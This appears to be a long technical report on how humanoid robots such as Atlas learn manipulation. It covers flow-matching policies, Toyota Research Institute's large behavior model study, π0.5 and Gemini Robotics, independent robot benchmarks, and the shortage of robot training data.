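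The network is a diffusion transformer with 450 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This is small compared with today's leading language models. Transformers, which most language models also use, let each part of the input influence every part of the output. In diffusion, a method also common in image generators, the network starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into its output.

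### Flow matching

A network that predicts an action directly, and is penalised for the squared difference from what the operator did, would be simpler but would work badly when people do the same job in different ways. Suppose half of the operators move a hand 10 centimetres left to get around an obstacle, and half move it 10 centimetres right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is no sideways movement, which sends the hand into the obstacle.

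Boston Dynamics instead uses flow matching, which trains the network to turn random noise into a plausible action. The company has not published its exact formula. In the usual form, *A* is a demonstrated sequence of actions, *ε* is a set of random numbers the same size as *A*, *o* is what the robot senses together with the instruction, and *τ* is a number between 0 and 1.

1. **Mix the action with noise.** The mixture is *A*_τ = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*. It is pure noise at *τ* = 0 and the demonstrated action at *τ* = 1.
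2. **Train the network to predict the direction from noise to action.** That direction is *A* − *ε*, so training minimises the average of ‖*v*(*A*_τ, *o*, *τ*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖², where *v* is the network's prediction.
3. **Follow the direction at run time.** The software draws fresh noise and repeatedly applies *A*_(τ+δ) = *A*_τ + *δ* · *v*(*A*_τ, *o*, *τ*), in small steps *δ*, until *τ* reaches 1.

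Suppose the demonstrated value is a single number, 10, the noise is −2 and *τ* is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1, and the correct direction is 10 − (−2) = 12. Following that direction for the remaining 0.75 leads from 1 to 1 + 0.75 × 12 = 10, which is the demonstrated value.

The network still learns an average, because many combinations of action and noise can produce the same mixture. But it averages only over the combinations that fit the current mixture, and fewer fit as *τ* rises. In the obstacle example, noise that starts slightly to the left flows towards −10 and noise that starts slightly to the right flows towards +10, so the robot takes one of the two routes that people used.

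Barreiros and colleagues mostly used ordinary diffusion, which is closely related to flow matching. In diffusion, the network predicts the noise and removes it in steps. Their later data release, *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), also covers versions that use flow matching, but only in simulation.

### Action chunks and timing

The network predicts 48 actions at a time, called an action chunk, which covers 1.6 seconds at 30 actions per second. Atlas generally carries out only the first 24 actions, which takes 0.8 seconds, before the network predicts a new chunk from new images. Model predictive control also replans repeatedly in this way.

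The policy does not change its planned actions during those 0.8 seconds, so if the Spot leg slips out of the gripper just after a prediction, the hand may keep moving towards the shelf as if it still held the leg. An uncorrected lean would grow about 14-fold in that time, so the lower-level controller keeps Atlas upright between predictions.

The policy predicts each action and when it should happen, so engineers can run a chunk faster than the operator performed it without retraining the policy. At double speed, 24 actions take 0.4 seconds, and Atlas reacts to new images twice as often. Boston Dynamics found that it could generally run policies at 1.5 to 2 times the original speed "without significantly affecting policy performance", on both the test stand and the full robot. It did not publish success rates at the different speeds.

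Physics limits how much Atlas can speed up a demonstrated movement. Playing a movement *s* times faster multiplies its speeds by *s* but its accelerations by *s*², so double speed requires four times the acceleration and triple speed nine times. A firmly gripped rigid part may withstand this, but a hanging cloth will swing differently than in the demonstration. Boston Dynamics has shown a run at triple speed, but its general claim extends only to double speed.

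### How small errors grow

Imitation learning has a weakness called compounding error. Training minimises the policy's error on the observations in the recordings, but once the policy controls the robot, its own actions determine what it observes next. If Atlas reaches for the leg and its hand ends up a centimetre too far to the left, few recordings continue from there, because skilled operators rarely made that mistake, and the next prediction will probably be a little worse. The hand may then be 3 centimetres off, in a position that no recording covers, so the policy has no example of how to get back.

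As a simplified example, suppose each prediction has a 1 percent chance of putting the robot in a situation it cannot recover from. A one-minute task at normal speed requires 60/0.8 = 75 predictions, so the robot has a 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47 percent, chance of finishing. More generally, if *q* is the chance of such an error at each prediction and *N* is the number of predictions, the expected number of predictions made after an error is roughly *qN*²/2 when errors are rare. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples that number.

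Action chunks help by reducing *N*. A policy that chose a new action for every camera image would make 1,800 choices in that minute, and each could start a drift. Chunks also keep a movement consistent, because the policy cannot switch from the left-hand route to the right-hand one halfway through a chunk. But longer chunks also delay the robot's reactions, so they are not always better.

To collect recovery data, operators deliberately put the robot in a bad position and record how to get out of it, so that the training data covers such positions. If the policy in the example still made just as many errors but learned to recover from nine out of ten, the chance of an unrecoverable error would fall to 0.1 percent per prediction, and it would finish the task about 93 percent of the time.

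### The Spot Workshop task

The main demonstration of the Atlas model is a task Boston Dynamics calls "Spot Workshop". Atlas first takes Spot legs from a cart, folds them and places them on a shelf. It then takes face plates from the cart, pulls out a bin on the bottom shelf and puts the plates in it. Finally, it turns to a blue bin behind it and moves handfuls of the remaining parts into a large tilting cart. The task requires Atlas to step, squat and change its grip on parts as well as pick them up.

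One policy performed the whole sequence in an uncut video. It received a new written instruction for each of the three stages, so the decision about what to do next came from outside the policy.

In the video, people interfered with Atlas's work by moving the box, partly closing it and putting items on the floor, according to Toyota UK's *AI-powered robot developed by Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute* (2025). When a part fell or the lid closed, early versions of the policy could not handle it. Boston Dynamics added demonstrations of Atlas recovering from such events and retrained the network without changing the algorithm, and the new policy could react to them.

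This supports the idea that demonstrations can replace a lot of programming. Toyota Research Institute (2025) said that new abilities no longer required "a single new line of code". But people still had to foresee the problem, record solutions and check the recordings. It is unclear how well the policy handles mishaps that nobody demonstrated, such as a lid that comes off completely.

Boston Dynamics did not publish a success rate for Spot Workshop, the number of attempts behind the video, how often Atlas recovered when something went wrong, or how many demonstrations the task needed. Nor did it publish these figures for the other tasks it lists, which a single policy performed on the test stand. They include tying a rope, flipping a barstool, spreading a tablecloth and handling a 10-kilogram car tyre. The video shows that Atlas can do the whole job without a teleoperator, but not how reliably.

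### Toyota Research Institute's controlled study

Toyota Research Institute published success rates for large behavior models, though on simpler robots. Barreiros and colleagues used pairs of robot arms fixed to tables, with two-fingered grippers and up to six cameras. Their policy predicted 16 actions at a time, covering 1.6 seconds, and carried out eight of them, covering 0.8 seconds, before predicting again. The Atlas model uses the same two durations.

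They compared three kinds of policy with the same network design.

- **Single-task:** trained from scratch on demonstrations of one task.
- **Pretrained:** trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, covering more than 500 of the institute's own tasks as well as public robot data.
- **Fine-tuned:** the pretrained model after further training on demonstrations of the one task.

There were eight physical tasks and 24 simulated ones. Three of the physical tasks were short and had been part of the pretraining: putting a kiwi in the centre of the table, turning a mug the right way up, and pushing a coaster to a mug. The other five were new and much longer: clearing a kitchen counter, fitting a rotor to a bicycle wheel, coring and slicing an apple, cleaning a litter box, and setting a breakfast tray. The apple task could take three minutes because the robot also had to wipe the knife and put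 it away.

The researchers tested each policy under each set of conditions 50 times per physical task and about 200 times per simulated task, for a total of 1,800 physical trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. In the physical trials, the operator did not know which policy was controlling the robot. The policies ran in random order and faced the same starting arrangements, which the operator recreated by matching the live camera picture to a reference image. A separate group checked about 27 percent of the physical trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 percent of those.

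Barreiros and colleagues compared policies using a statistical test that limits the chance of finding a difference where none existed to 5 percent, with stricter thresholds for comparisons of more than two policies. They also tested the policies under changed conditions. In the physical trials they introduced unfamiliar objects and clutter or used a different robot station, and in simulation they mainly changed the lighting, textures and camera positions.

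Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned model beat the single-task policy in every setting, but the results for individual tasks were less uniform. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the fine-tuned model's success rate was higher by a statistically significant margin.

| Tasks | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, physical | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
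| In the pretraining data, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| New and short, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and long, physical | 2 of 5 | – |
| New and long, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Pretraining seems to help most when conditions change, at least on tasks short enough for the robot to finish reasonably often. Few policies finished the long tasks, so the researchers also counted the steps the robot completed. By that measure, the fine-tuned model was significantly better than the single-task policy on four of the five physical tasks. The fine-tuned model sometimes set the whole breakfast tray, which the single-task policy never did.

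On the long simulated tasks, the fine-tuned model matched a single-task policy with less than 30 percent of the demonstrations. On the breakfast tray task, it completed more steps with 15 percent of the 229 demonstrations, or about 34, than a single-task policy trained on all of them. On the study's project page, Barreiros and colleagues summarise the saving as three to five times less data. This fits Tedrake's prediction, quoted in The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics and TRI use large behavior models to train Atlas humanoid* (2025), that new skills will need fewer demonstrations as the models improve. The gains also rose smoothly with the amount of pretraining.

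The results were much weaker without fine-tuning. In simulation, the pretrained model was statistically indistinguishable from single-task policies overall, and on the physical robots under usual conditions it was worse. One cause was that it sometimes did the wrong task, probably because the part of the network that processes language was small. The success rates for two of the physical tasks show the difference and how much the results depend on the time allowed. The last column counts only trials that finished within the simulator's time limit.

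| Task and policy | Success, operator decides when to stop | Success within the simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, single-task | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi, pretrained | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi, fine-tuned | 82% | 70% |
| Mug, single-task | 84% | 46% |
| Mug, pretrained | 56% | 28% |
| Mug, fine-tuned | 88% | 50% |

On the mug task, fine-tuning brought almost no gain over the single-task policy. The time limit had a much larger effect, cutting success from 88 to 50 percent, because the robot often succeeded only after mistakes and retries. Such delays may be acceptable in a laboratory, but not on a production line. The absolute rates should be read cautiously because the researchers aimed for tasks hard enough to produce success rates of around 50 percent.

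In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 33.5 percent of trials, compared with 68.5 percent for the single-task policy. In 89 of the fine-tuned model's 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position. The likely cause is the pause at the start of many recordings. A policy can learn from these pauses to keep a motionless robot still, and because the scene then does not change, it keeps making the same prediction. Removing the pauses from the pretraining data made robots start promptly, but the pretrained model then did the wrong task more often.

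After the study's trials, the researchers found a coding error that had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. A smaller test in simulation suggested that the error made little difference under usual conditions and slightly reduced the pretrained model's performance under changed ones. The statistics also do not account for the possibility that a second training run on the same data could produce a somewhat better or worse policy. Barreiros and colleagues later published a version of the study in *Science Robotics*.

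Their warning about small samples applies throughout robotics. With 50 trials, the uncertainty range for a success rate is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, so many published improvements may be noise. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting the difference between 84 and 88 percent on the mug task would take more than 1,000 trials of each policy. Boston Dynamics' claim about running policies at up to double speed is hard to assess for the same reason. If it rests on a few dozen trials, the company could easily have missed a ten-point drop in success rate.

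The study is good evidence that pretraining on many tasks makes it easier to teach a robot the next one. It is weaker evidence for using one general model for everything, which is closer to what Boston Dynamics showed on Atlas. The company's account of Spot Workshop describes a single policy trained on all tasks and does not mention separate fine-tuning. That policy resembles the study's pretrained model, which did not consistently beat single-task policies. The Atlas model differs in size, data and training method, so it may well do better, but only a comparison on Atlas could confirm that.

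### Atlas policies in 2026

In a 2026 history of Atlas, Boston Dynamics writes that it developed the robot's behaviours for parts sequencing with a mix of training techniques, including teleoperated demonstrations and reinforcement learning in simulation. It also claims that Atlas fleets can take on new tasks in less than a day. When Rodriguez and colleagues described the refrigerator lift, they presented training in a day as a goal and acknowledged that the lift had taken longer. Neither account gives success rates for handling tasks.

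Rodriguez and colleagues also argue that policies trained mainly on demonstrations rely too much on constant camera feedback, make contact almost only through the robot's fingers, and deal mostly with light objects. These limits help explain why the company used reinforcement learning for the refrigerator. The two methods can also work together, with a teleoperated demonstration serving as the reference movement that reinforcement learning refines.

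Other researchers are trying to do without teleoperation. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a method unrelated to the robot of the same name. It enabled a humanoid to succeed in 29, 28 and 30 out of 30 attempts at three benchmark tasks that involve picking up objects, using one video of a person and no robot demonstrations of the tasks. A diffusion policy trained on 100 robot demonstrations per task succeeded 8, 0 and 24 times. But the best of the other policies trained on those demonstrations did about as well as the video method. The benchmark also tolerates hand-position errors of about a centimetre, which would be too large for many assembly jobs.

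Toyota Research Institute followed up with *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*. In it, Lin, Arora and colleagues write that large behavior models still generalise poorly beyond their training because the available robot data covers too few situations. They study whether training on other kinds of data at the same time can fill the gaps.

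## How robots handle unfamiliar objects, places and instructions

Atlas learned its Spot Workshop task from recordings of the same parts, cart and shelf that it later worked with. Conditions vary more in a working factory. A supplier may alter the shape of a bracket, someone may move a rack, or a supervisor may ask for a job in words that are new to the robot. Researchers use the term generalisation for a policy's ability to cope with situations outside its training data.

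### Four kinds of novelty

| What is new | Example | What the policy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A familiar bracket lies 20 centimetres further left | A small adjustment to a movement it has learned |
| Object | The bracket has a new shape | A grip that suits an unknown shape, weight and surface |
| Place | The same job moves to another plant | A way to find the parts and the shelf in an unfamiliar scene |
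| Task | The robot must bolt the bracket on instead of storing it | Movements that nobody demonstrated for this purpose |

Success at one row of this table is weak evidence of success at the next, because each row involves a different kind of change. If operators recorded grasps with the bracket 10 and 30 centimetres from the edge of a cart, a network can handle 20 centimetres by interpolating between them. It cannot interpolate in the same way between gripping a mug and gripping a bag of screws. A new place changes nearly everything in the camera image but leaves the required movements much the same, so it mostly tests perception. A new task may involve only familiar objects but require a movement that is missing from the training data.

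The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. A mug in a new colour and a mug without a handle are both new objects, but only the second needs a new grip. When a company claims that its robot handles "unseen objects", it matters a lot which kind of new object it means.

### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a model already trained on images and text, mostly from the web. Robot recordings are scarce and show few kinds of object, whereas the web has pictures and descriptions of many more. A robot that has never handled a colander might still find one on a kitchen counter, because the underlying model learned to connect the word with the shape.

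*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more complete recipes for helping robots handle unfamiliar situations. The American company Physical Intelligence built the model, also called π0.5, in four steps.

1. **Start with a vision-language model.** It divides images into patches and text into tokens (pieces of words), and a transformer processes them as a single sequence.
2. **Turn movements into tokens.** Software rescales every movement command to a number between −1 and 1 and compresses each action chunk into tokens. The model can then predict movements much as a language model predicts the next word.
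3. **Train on mixed data.** The mixture contains recordings from many kinds of robot, captioned images, questions about pictures, and labels that divide long jobs into short ones.
4. **Specialise.** Producing tokens one after another is too slow for a moving robot. The researchers therefore added a smaller network, the action expert, which generates a whole chunk by flow matching in 10 steps, and trained the combined model further on household recordings.

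For the robot recordings, training maximises the average of log π(*A* | *o*, ℓ), where *A* is the recorded action chunk, *o* is what the robot sensed and ℓ is the instruction. This is still imitation learning, so small errors can compound, but the pretrained model provides a better starting point for interpreting *o* and ℓ. Black and colleagues also kept web data in the mixture during the last step so that the model would not lose its pretrained knowledge while it specialised.

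### A slow planner and a fast policy

Cleaning a kitchen takes hundreds of action chunks, and the right next movement depends on what the robot has already done. Many developers therefore divide the work. A slower reasoning model looks at the scene and sets a subgoal, such as "pick up the plate", and a fast policy moves the body to achieve it. If *g* is the subgoal, the combined system is

π(*A*, *g* | *o*, ℓ) = π(*g* | *o*, ℓ) · π(*A* | *o*, *g*)

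The last factor contains *g* but not ℓ, so the fast policy never receives the original instruction. If a person asks the robot to be careful with the cracked plate and the planner reduces this to "pick up the plate", the warning does not reach the fast policy.

Google DeepMind uses separate models for planning and movement. It released a planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for embodied reasoning), alongside a vision-language-action model (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes the planner's successor as a "high-level brain" that can talk to people, search the web, and hand off movement to any vision-language-action model. A developer can therefore replace the planner without retraining the model that controls movement. π0.5 uses one model for both, which chooses subgoals less often than it chooses actions.

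Black and colleagues tested how much the planning level contributes by replacing it while keeping the fast level the same. The complete π0.5 performed best, even better than when a human expert chose the subgoals. A version that was trained on subgoals but did not produce any while running came second, so much of the benefit comes from training on labelled steps rather than from planning during the task. GPT-4, a general language model with no robot training, performed worst, although the researchers had given it a description of the task and a list of the most common subgoals. One possible reason for the expert's surprising loss is that the model's subgoals are closer than a person's to the phrasing the fast level was trained on.

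### One instruction, step by step

Suppose someone asks Atlas, which is standing at a cart, to put the new bracket away with the others. Its training data contains no bracket of this shape. The table shows an imagined run with a two-level system.

| Step | How the planner can fail | How the fast policy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the part | It mistakes a hinge for the bracket | – |
| Find where it belongs | The right bin is behind the robot, out of view | – |
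| Set a subgoal | It omits a detail, or the bin is already full | – |
| Pick the part up | It moves on before the grip is secure | It grips the light end, and the part swings and slips |
| Carry and place it | It sends the robot to the wrong shelf | The part sticks out further than familiar ones and hits the shelf |
| Check the result | It accepts a bracket balanced on the rim of the bin | – |

The pretrained model helps most in the top half of the table. It has probably learned what brackets look like and that people store similar parts together, but it has learned much less about how this bracket will behave in a hand, since photographs don't record weight or friction.

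If each of the six steps works 95 percent of the time, the whole job works only about 74 percent of the time. If a planner detects four out of five failures and the robot then gets one more try, each step succeeds about 98.8 percent of the time and the whole job about 93 percent. This calculation assumes that a failed step leaves things as they were, which is optimistic if the robot drops a part.

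Checking can also go wrong in the other direction, as when π0.5 opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. Some tasks are impossible, and the robot should then ask for help. That still counts as an intervention, but it is less disruptive than a crash. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible and call a person when it is uncertain.

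### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues ran one of the most informative tests of how robots handle unfamiliar places. Their wheeled robots had two arms, two-fingered grippers and four cameras. The training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6 percent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as other kinds of robots and the web.

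The researchers tested the robots in three real homes that were absent from the training data. In the kitchens and bedrooms, the robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. A person gave only a general command, and the model generated steps such as "pick up the cup". Most tasks took two to five minutes, and the researchers averaged the results over 10 trials. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50 percent.

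Black and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded consistently in all three homes. They also had it clean whole kitchens and bedrooms, which took 10 to 15 minutes. The scores include partial credit, so they overstate how well the robot would do in a factory, where leaving one part in six on the cart means the job isn't finished.

In mock homes, the researchers compared a version of the model trained on 104 locations with one trained on data from the test homes. The two did about equally well, so being in an unfamiliar room barely hurt the robot's performance on these chores. Two other versions skipped the broad first stage of training on other robots and tasks. Both did much worse, even though one of them had trained on data from the test homes, so varied experience apparently mattered more than familiarity with the room.

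New objects were harder. In another test, the robot had to pick a named item from several on a counter and put it in a drawer or sink. Such tests need several items because a policy that ignores the instruction can still score well if there is only one thing to pick up. As the researchers added training locations, success rose faster for familiar kinds of object than for unfamiliar ones. Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to the cleaning scores but lowered performance on unfamiliar kinds of object. Leaving out the recordings from other robots lowered both.

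The experiment provides the least evidence about new tasks, because the test chores resembled those in the training data and only the rooms were unfamiliar. Some failures also had physical causes. Unfamiliar drawer handles caused persistent trouble, some cabinets were hard for the robot to open, and the robot's own arm could block its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe.

### Gemini Robotics and Atlas

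Boston Dynamics announced a partnership with Google DeepMind on 5 January 2026, the same day it unveiled the product version of Atlas. Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics* (2026) describes a plan to integrate the Gemini Robotics models with Atlas. Both companies would conduct the research, and the first application would be car manufacturing. Boston Dynamics said in the launch announcement that it was scheduled to deliver a fleet of Atlas robots to Google DeepMind in 2026. The companies also planned to try Gemini-controlled Atlas robots in Hyundai factories within months, according to the newsletter item *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up*.

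The division of labour makes sense in theory, since Boston Dynamics has long experience with balance and whole-body movement, and Google DeepMind has a large general model that already connects words with objects. The most specific result of their collaboration so far is in inspection. In a statement quoted by Human Progress, Google DeepMind credits its work with Boston Dynamics for the idea of teaching its ER 1.6 planner to read gauges and sight glasses. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the later ER 2 steered a Spot robot to fetch a snack.

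Most of the evidence on humanoids published in 2026 concerns another company's robot. In July, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, its first model to control an entire humanoid, and demonstrated it on Apollo 2, a robot made by the American company Apptronik. When told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, Apollo walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps and put it in the bin. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. The announcement thanks Boston Dynamics as a partner but includes no demonstration on Atlas.

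A newer version followed on 10 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. In a trial with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, the planner tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands of an Apollo 2 as it picked parts and packed them into kits. Google DeepMind reported a success rate of 96 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

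A 96 percent success rate is high for a learned policy in an industrial trial, and the job is close to the parts sequencing that Hyundai wants from Atlas. But at 60 picks an hour, that rate means more than two failures an hour. EconoTimes doesn't give the number of attempts or mention whether any parts were new to the model, so the figure is better evidence of skill at one job than of generalisation. It is also unclear how much of that skill would transfer to Atlas, which has different hands and proportions.

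A smaller version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which runs on the robot's own computer, adapted to new two-armed robots within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Some of those robots had very different shapes and sensors. A full humanoid is a bigger change, but if adaptation works similarly for Atlas, moving a Gemini policy onto it should not require training from scratch.

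### Tests that outsiders run on real robots

Companies choose the tasks, rooms and videos for their own announcements. Independent benchmarks test policies from many developers on real robots under the same rules, and the results look much less impressive.

*RoboChallenge* (2025) describes a service that tests developers' models on 10 robots of four types. Developers keep their models on their own computers, receive camera images over the internet and send back commands. The first test set, Table30, has 30 tasks for stationary arms. Developers can train a separate policy for each task or enter the harder generalist track, where one policy must do all the tasks assigned to a type of robot. The organisers publish the recordings, so lucky runs are harder to hide.

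*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (June 2026) reported a generalist success rate of 45 percent for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared with 37 percent for a rival called DM0. *StarVLA-α* (2026) gives results for 11 of the tasks, all on one type of arm, and includes π0.5 for comparison.

| Tasks | Model | Tasks completed | Progress score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, generalist track | Qwen-RobotManip | 45% | 59.8 |
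| All 30, generalist track | DM0 | 37% | 48.4 |
| 11 on the ARX5 arm | StarVLA-α | 33.6% | 54.5 |
| 11 on the ARX5 arm | π0.5 | 12.7% | 27.6 |

Later entries may have beaten these scores, but in mid-2026 a leading generalist model failed more than half the time. RoboChallenge doesn't require much generalisation, because developers receive recordings of the test tasks and are supposed to train on them. The low score for π0.5, which did well in strangers' homes, suggests that the chores there allowed more error than Table30's tasks. A plate can go almost anywhere in a sink, whereas some of the benchmark tasks involve inserting one object into another.

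*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested generalisation more directly by letting evaluators at seven universities choose their own objects, surroundings and instructions, so developers could not prepare for a fixed test. All the sites used the same model of robot arm and gripper. For each comparison, a server picked two policies at random and hid their names. The evaluator ran both from nearly identical starting positions, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100, and said which was better and why. The initial study covered seven policies and 612 comparisons.

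To turn such preferences into a ranking, researchers often assume that policy A beats policy B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))), where θ is a policy's ability. If their abilities are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of winning, and if A's ability is higher by 1, it has a 73 percent chance. This works poorly if some tasks are so hard that both policies fail or so easy that both succeed, because researchers then learn almost nothing from the preference. Atreya and colleagues therefore estimated the difficulty of the tasks as well. With the same number of trials, their ranking was closer to the one from an exhaustive comparison than a ranking from conventional testing on fixed tasks was.

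However, a ranking doesn't show a factory owner how often the best policy fails, and it is open to abuse. In June 2026, Pertsch reported evidence of manipulation and changed the procedures (*Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, 2026). *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams had volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The organisers now mark models with few results. One of these, from the Chinese startup Spirit, was competing for first place at the time, so it was hard to tell which model led.

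The chip company NVIDIA runs another leaderboard, RoboLab, which publishes success counts as well as rankings. NVIDIA finds that the rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. π0, the predecessor of π0.5 and one of the best-known robotics models of 2024, ranked 20th of the 21 models listed. It completed 27 of 420 trials in one part of the test and 1 of 220 in the hardest part. Its low rank gives some idea of how fast the field has moved.

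Developers' own scores can also be difficult to reproduce. *RoboSeed* (2026) compares official results on 50 benchmark tasks with results from local runs of the same models. A model called LingBot officially succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts at handing over a block and 100 of 100 at lifting a pot, but in the local runs it succeeded in only 5 and 16. Another model, OpenWAM, scored nearly the same in the official and local runs on most tasks. The gaps suggest that some models work only in a rather exact set-up. They are not evidence of cheating, because the official and local runs followed different protocols.

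### Small changes, large drops

*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) measures this sensitivity in simulation by changing one part of the robot's set-up at a time. It builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks on which good models now succeed nearly every time. The table gives π0.5's success rate for each change, all at the same severity level.

| Group of tasks | Usual set-up | Camera turned | Camera moved | Robot's base moved |
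|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrangements | 98.4% | 97.6% | 75.2% | 89.6% |
| Different objects | 98.8% | 97.2% | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| Different goals | 97.6% | 93.2% | 73.4% | 82.0% |
| Long tasks | 92.6% | 85.4% | 56.0% | 86.2% |

Moving the camera reduced success the most on three of the four task groups, while disturbing the robot's proprioception made almost no difference. Other models had different weaknesses. On the tasks with new arrangements, OFT-Plus's success rate fell from 96.6 percent to 87.4 percent when the camera was moved, and to 58.4 percent when the robot's base was moved.

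A small change in camera angle can make a good policy fail. If a fixed camera looks straight down at a table from one metre, tilting it by 3 degrees shifts everything in the picture by the equivalent of about 5 centimetres on the table, enough to make many grasps miss. A policy can correct for this shift if it compares the position of its hand with that of the object, but not if it has learned a direct link between a spot in the picture and a set of joint angles. If the camera never moved during training, both kinds of policy fit the recordings equally well, so training does not favour the one that can correct for the shift.

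If every recording of a task has the same lamp overhead, the network may also learn to recognise the object partly by its shadow. If a scene in the training data always comes with the same instruction, the network can learn to ignore the words. The pretrained model of Barreiros and colleagues sometimes did the wrong task despite training on reworded instructions.

Some of this is manageable for Atlas in a factory, because Boston Dynamics builds every unit to the same design and Hyundai controls the lighting, which it could not do in a home.

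### Will more scale bring general ability?

Language models became general largely through larger networks and more varied text, and many roboticists expect robots to become general in the same way. They can cite the π0.5 experiment in which training on other homes worked as well as training in the test homes, and the smooth gains from pretraining that Barreiros and colleagues measured.

Sceptics can point to *LIBERO-RIG* and RoboChallenge. If a model trained on hundreds or thousands of hours of recordings succeeds a third less often when a camera moves, it has arguably learned how its training scenes look more than how to do the task. On this view, a larger model trained on similar recordings will have the same weakness.

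The two sets of results can be reconciled. Black and colleagues varied the number of training homes but kept the number of examples the same. Performance generally improved with more homes, so variety helped even without more data. A robot trained without varied camera positions would therefore be expected to do worse when the camera moves. An optimist can reply to the sceptic that developers only need to move the cameras during training.

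That probably works for cameras, but nobody can list in advance everything that varies in a home. Language models got unplanned variety from the web, and robots have no equivalent source. Black and colleagues, whose results are among the best evidence for optimism, write that handling the range of real situations "requires more than just scale", and they consider it infeasible to cover long household tasks by collecting robot recordings alone. They add variety by using data from other robots, the web and spoken instructions.

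A more decisive experiment would vary many conditions during training, then test the policy on a kind of change that the developers had deliberately left out, such as a wet surface. If increasing scale also made the policy more robust to that change, the comparison with language models would be much stronger. If each weakness instead needed its own data, progress would depend on how cheaply companies can collect it.

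### Why progress in mathematics and software has only partly carried over

AI systems have advanced very quickly in mathematics and programming, and robots have benefited mostly at the planning level. Reading a gauge, recognising an unfamiliar tool or dividing a job into steps draws on the same abilities as other work with images and text. GPT-4 performed poorly as a planner in the π0.5 study, but this is weak evidence against a benefit to planning, because the model was already old in 2025 and current ones are far more capable.

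Movement differs from mathematics partly because a failed proof does no damage. An AI system with a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem at each attempt has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one correct proof in 500 attempts. A program can check the proofs, and the failed attempts use only computing time. A robot handling a gearbox cannot drop it 99 times in order to succeed once. The proof checker also provides an automatic score for reinforcement learning, whereas with a physical robot someone often has to judge the result and put the objects back.

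The available data also differs. Mathematicians and programmers write their work down, so a proof or a program is already in the form that a language model produces. People who pack boxes don't write down how hard they squeeze, and even a perfect verbal description of packing would leave out most of what the fast policy has to output 50 times a second.

Simulation could narrow the gap, since it lets robots, too, fail with little consequence. According to EconoTimes, Google DeepMind says its general model Gemini 4 Argon sped up the development of Gemini Robotics 2.5 by serving as a simulation engine. Using a general model this way is less direct than having a language model control a robot's arms, but perhaps more promising. How well it works depends on how accurately the model can predict physical contact.

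## How much training data robots need and where it comes from

Imitation learning needs a record of what a robot sensed and what it did, but web videos contain almost no data about actions in a form a robot can use. A video of someone tightening a bolt shows roughly where the hand goes, but not the torque at the wrist or the pressure of the fingers, and a grip of 5 newtons can look the same as one of 20. Even a perfect record of the person's movements would need to be mapped onto the robot's joints.

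### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot training data comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset he knew of from teleoperated robots held about one year of recordings, which many operators and robots had taken most of a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

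A rough check supports the first figure. Someone who read 250 words a minute nonstop would read 131 million words a year, or about 13 trillion in 100,000 years, and developers train large language models on trillions of words.

The assumption that collection would continue at the same pace proved wrong within months. In November 2025 the robotics startup Generalist AI announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* a dataset of 270,000 hours, or 31 years, that was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. The company later explained that its base models learn from data recorded by wearable devices on people, not robots, so Goldberg might not count these hours. A fleet of working robots would collect data faster still. Each robot that records 16 hours a day produces two-thirds of a year of data per calendar year.

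| Who collects | Data per year | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's example | 1 year | 100,000 years |
| Generalist AI, late 2025 | 59 years | About 1,700 years |
| 1,000 robots, 16 hours a day | 667 years | 150 years |
| 25,000 robots, 16 hours a day | 16,667 years | 6 years |

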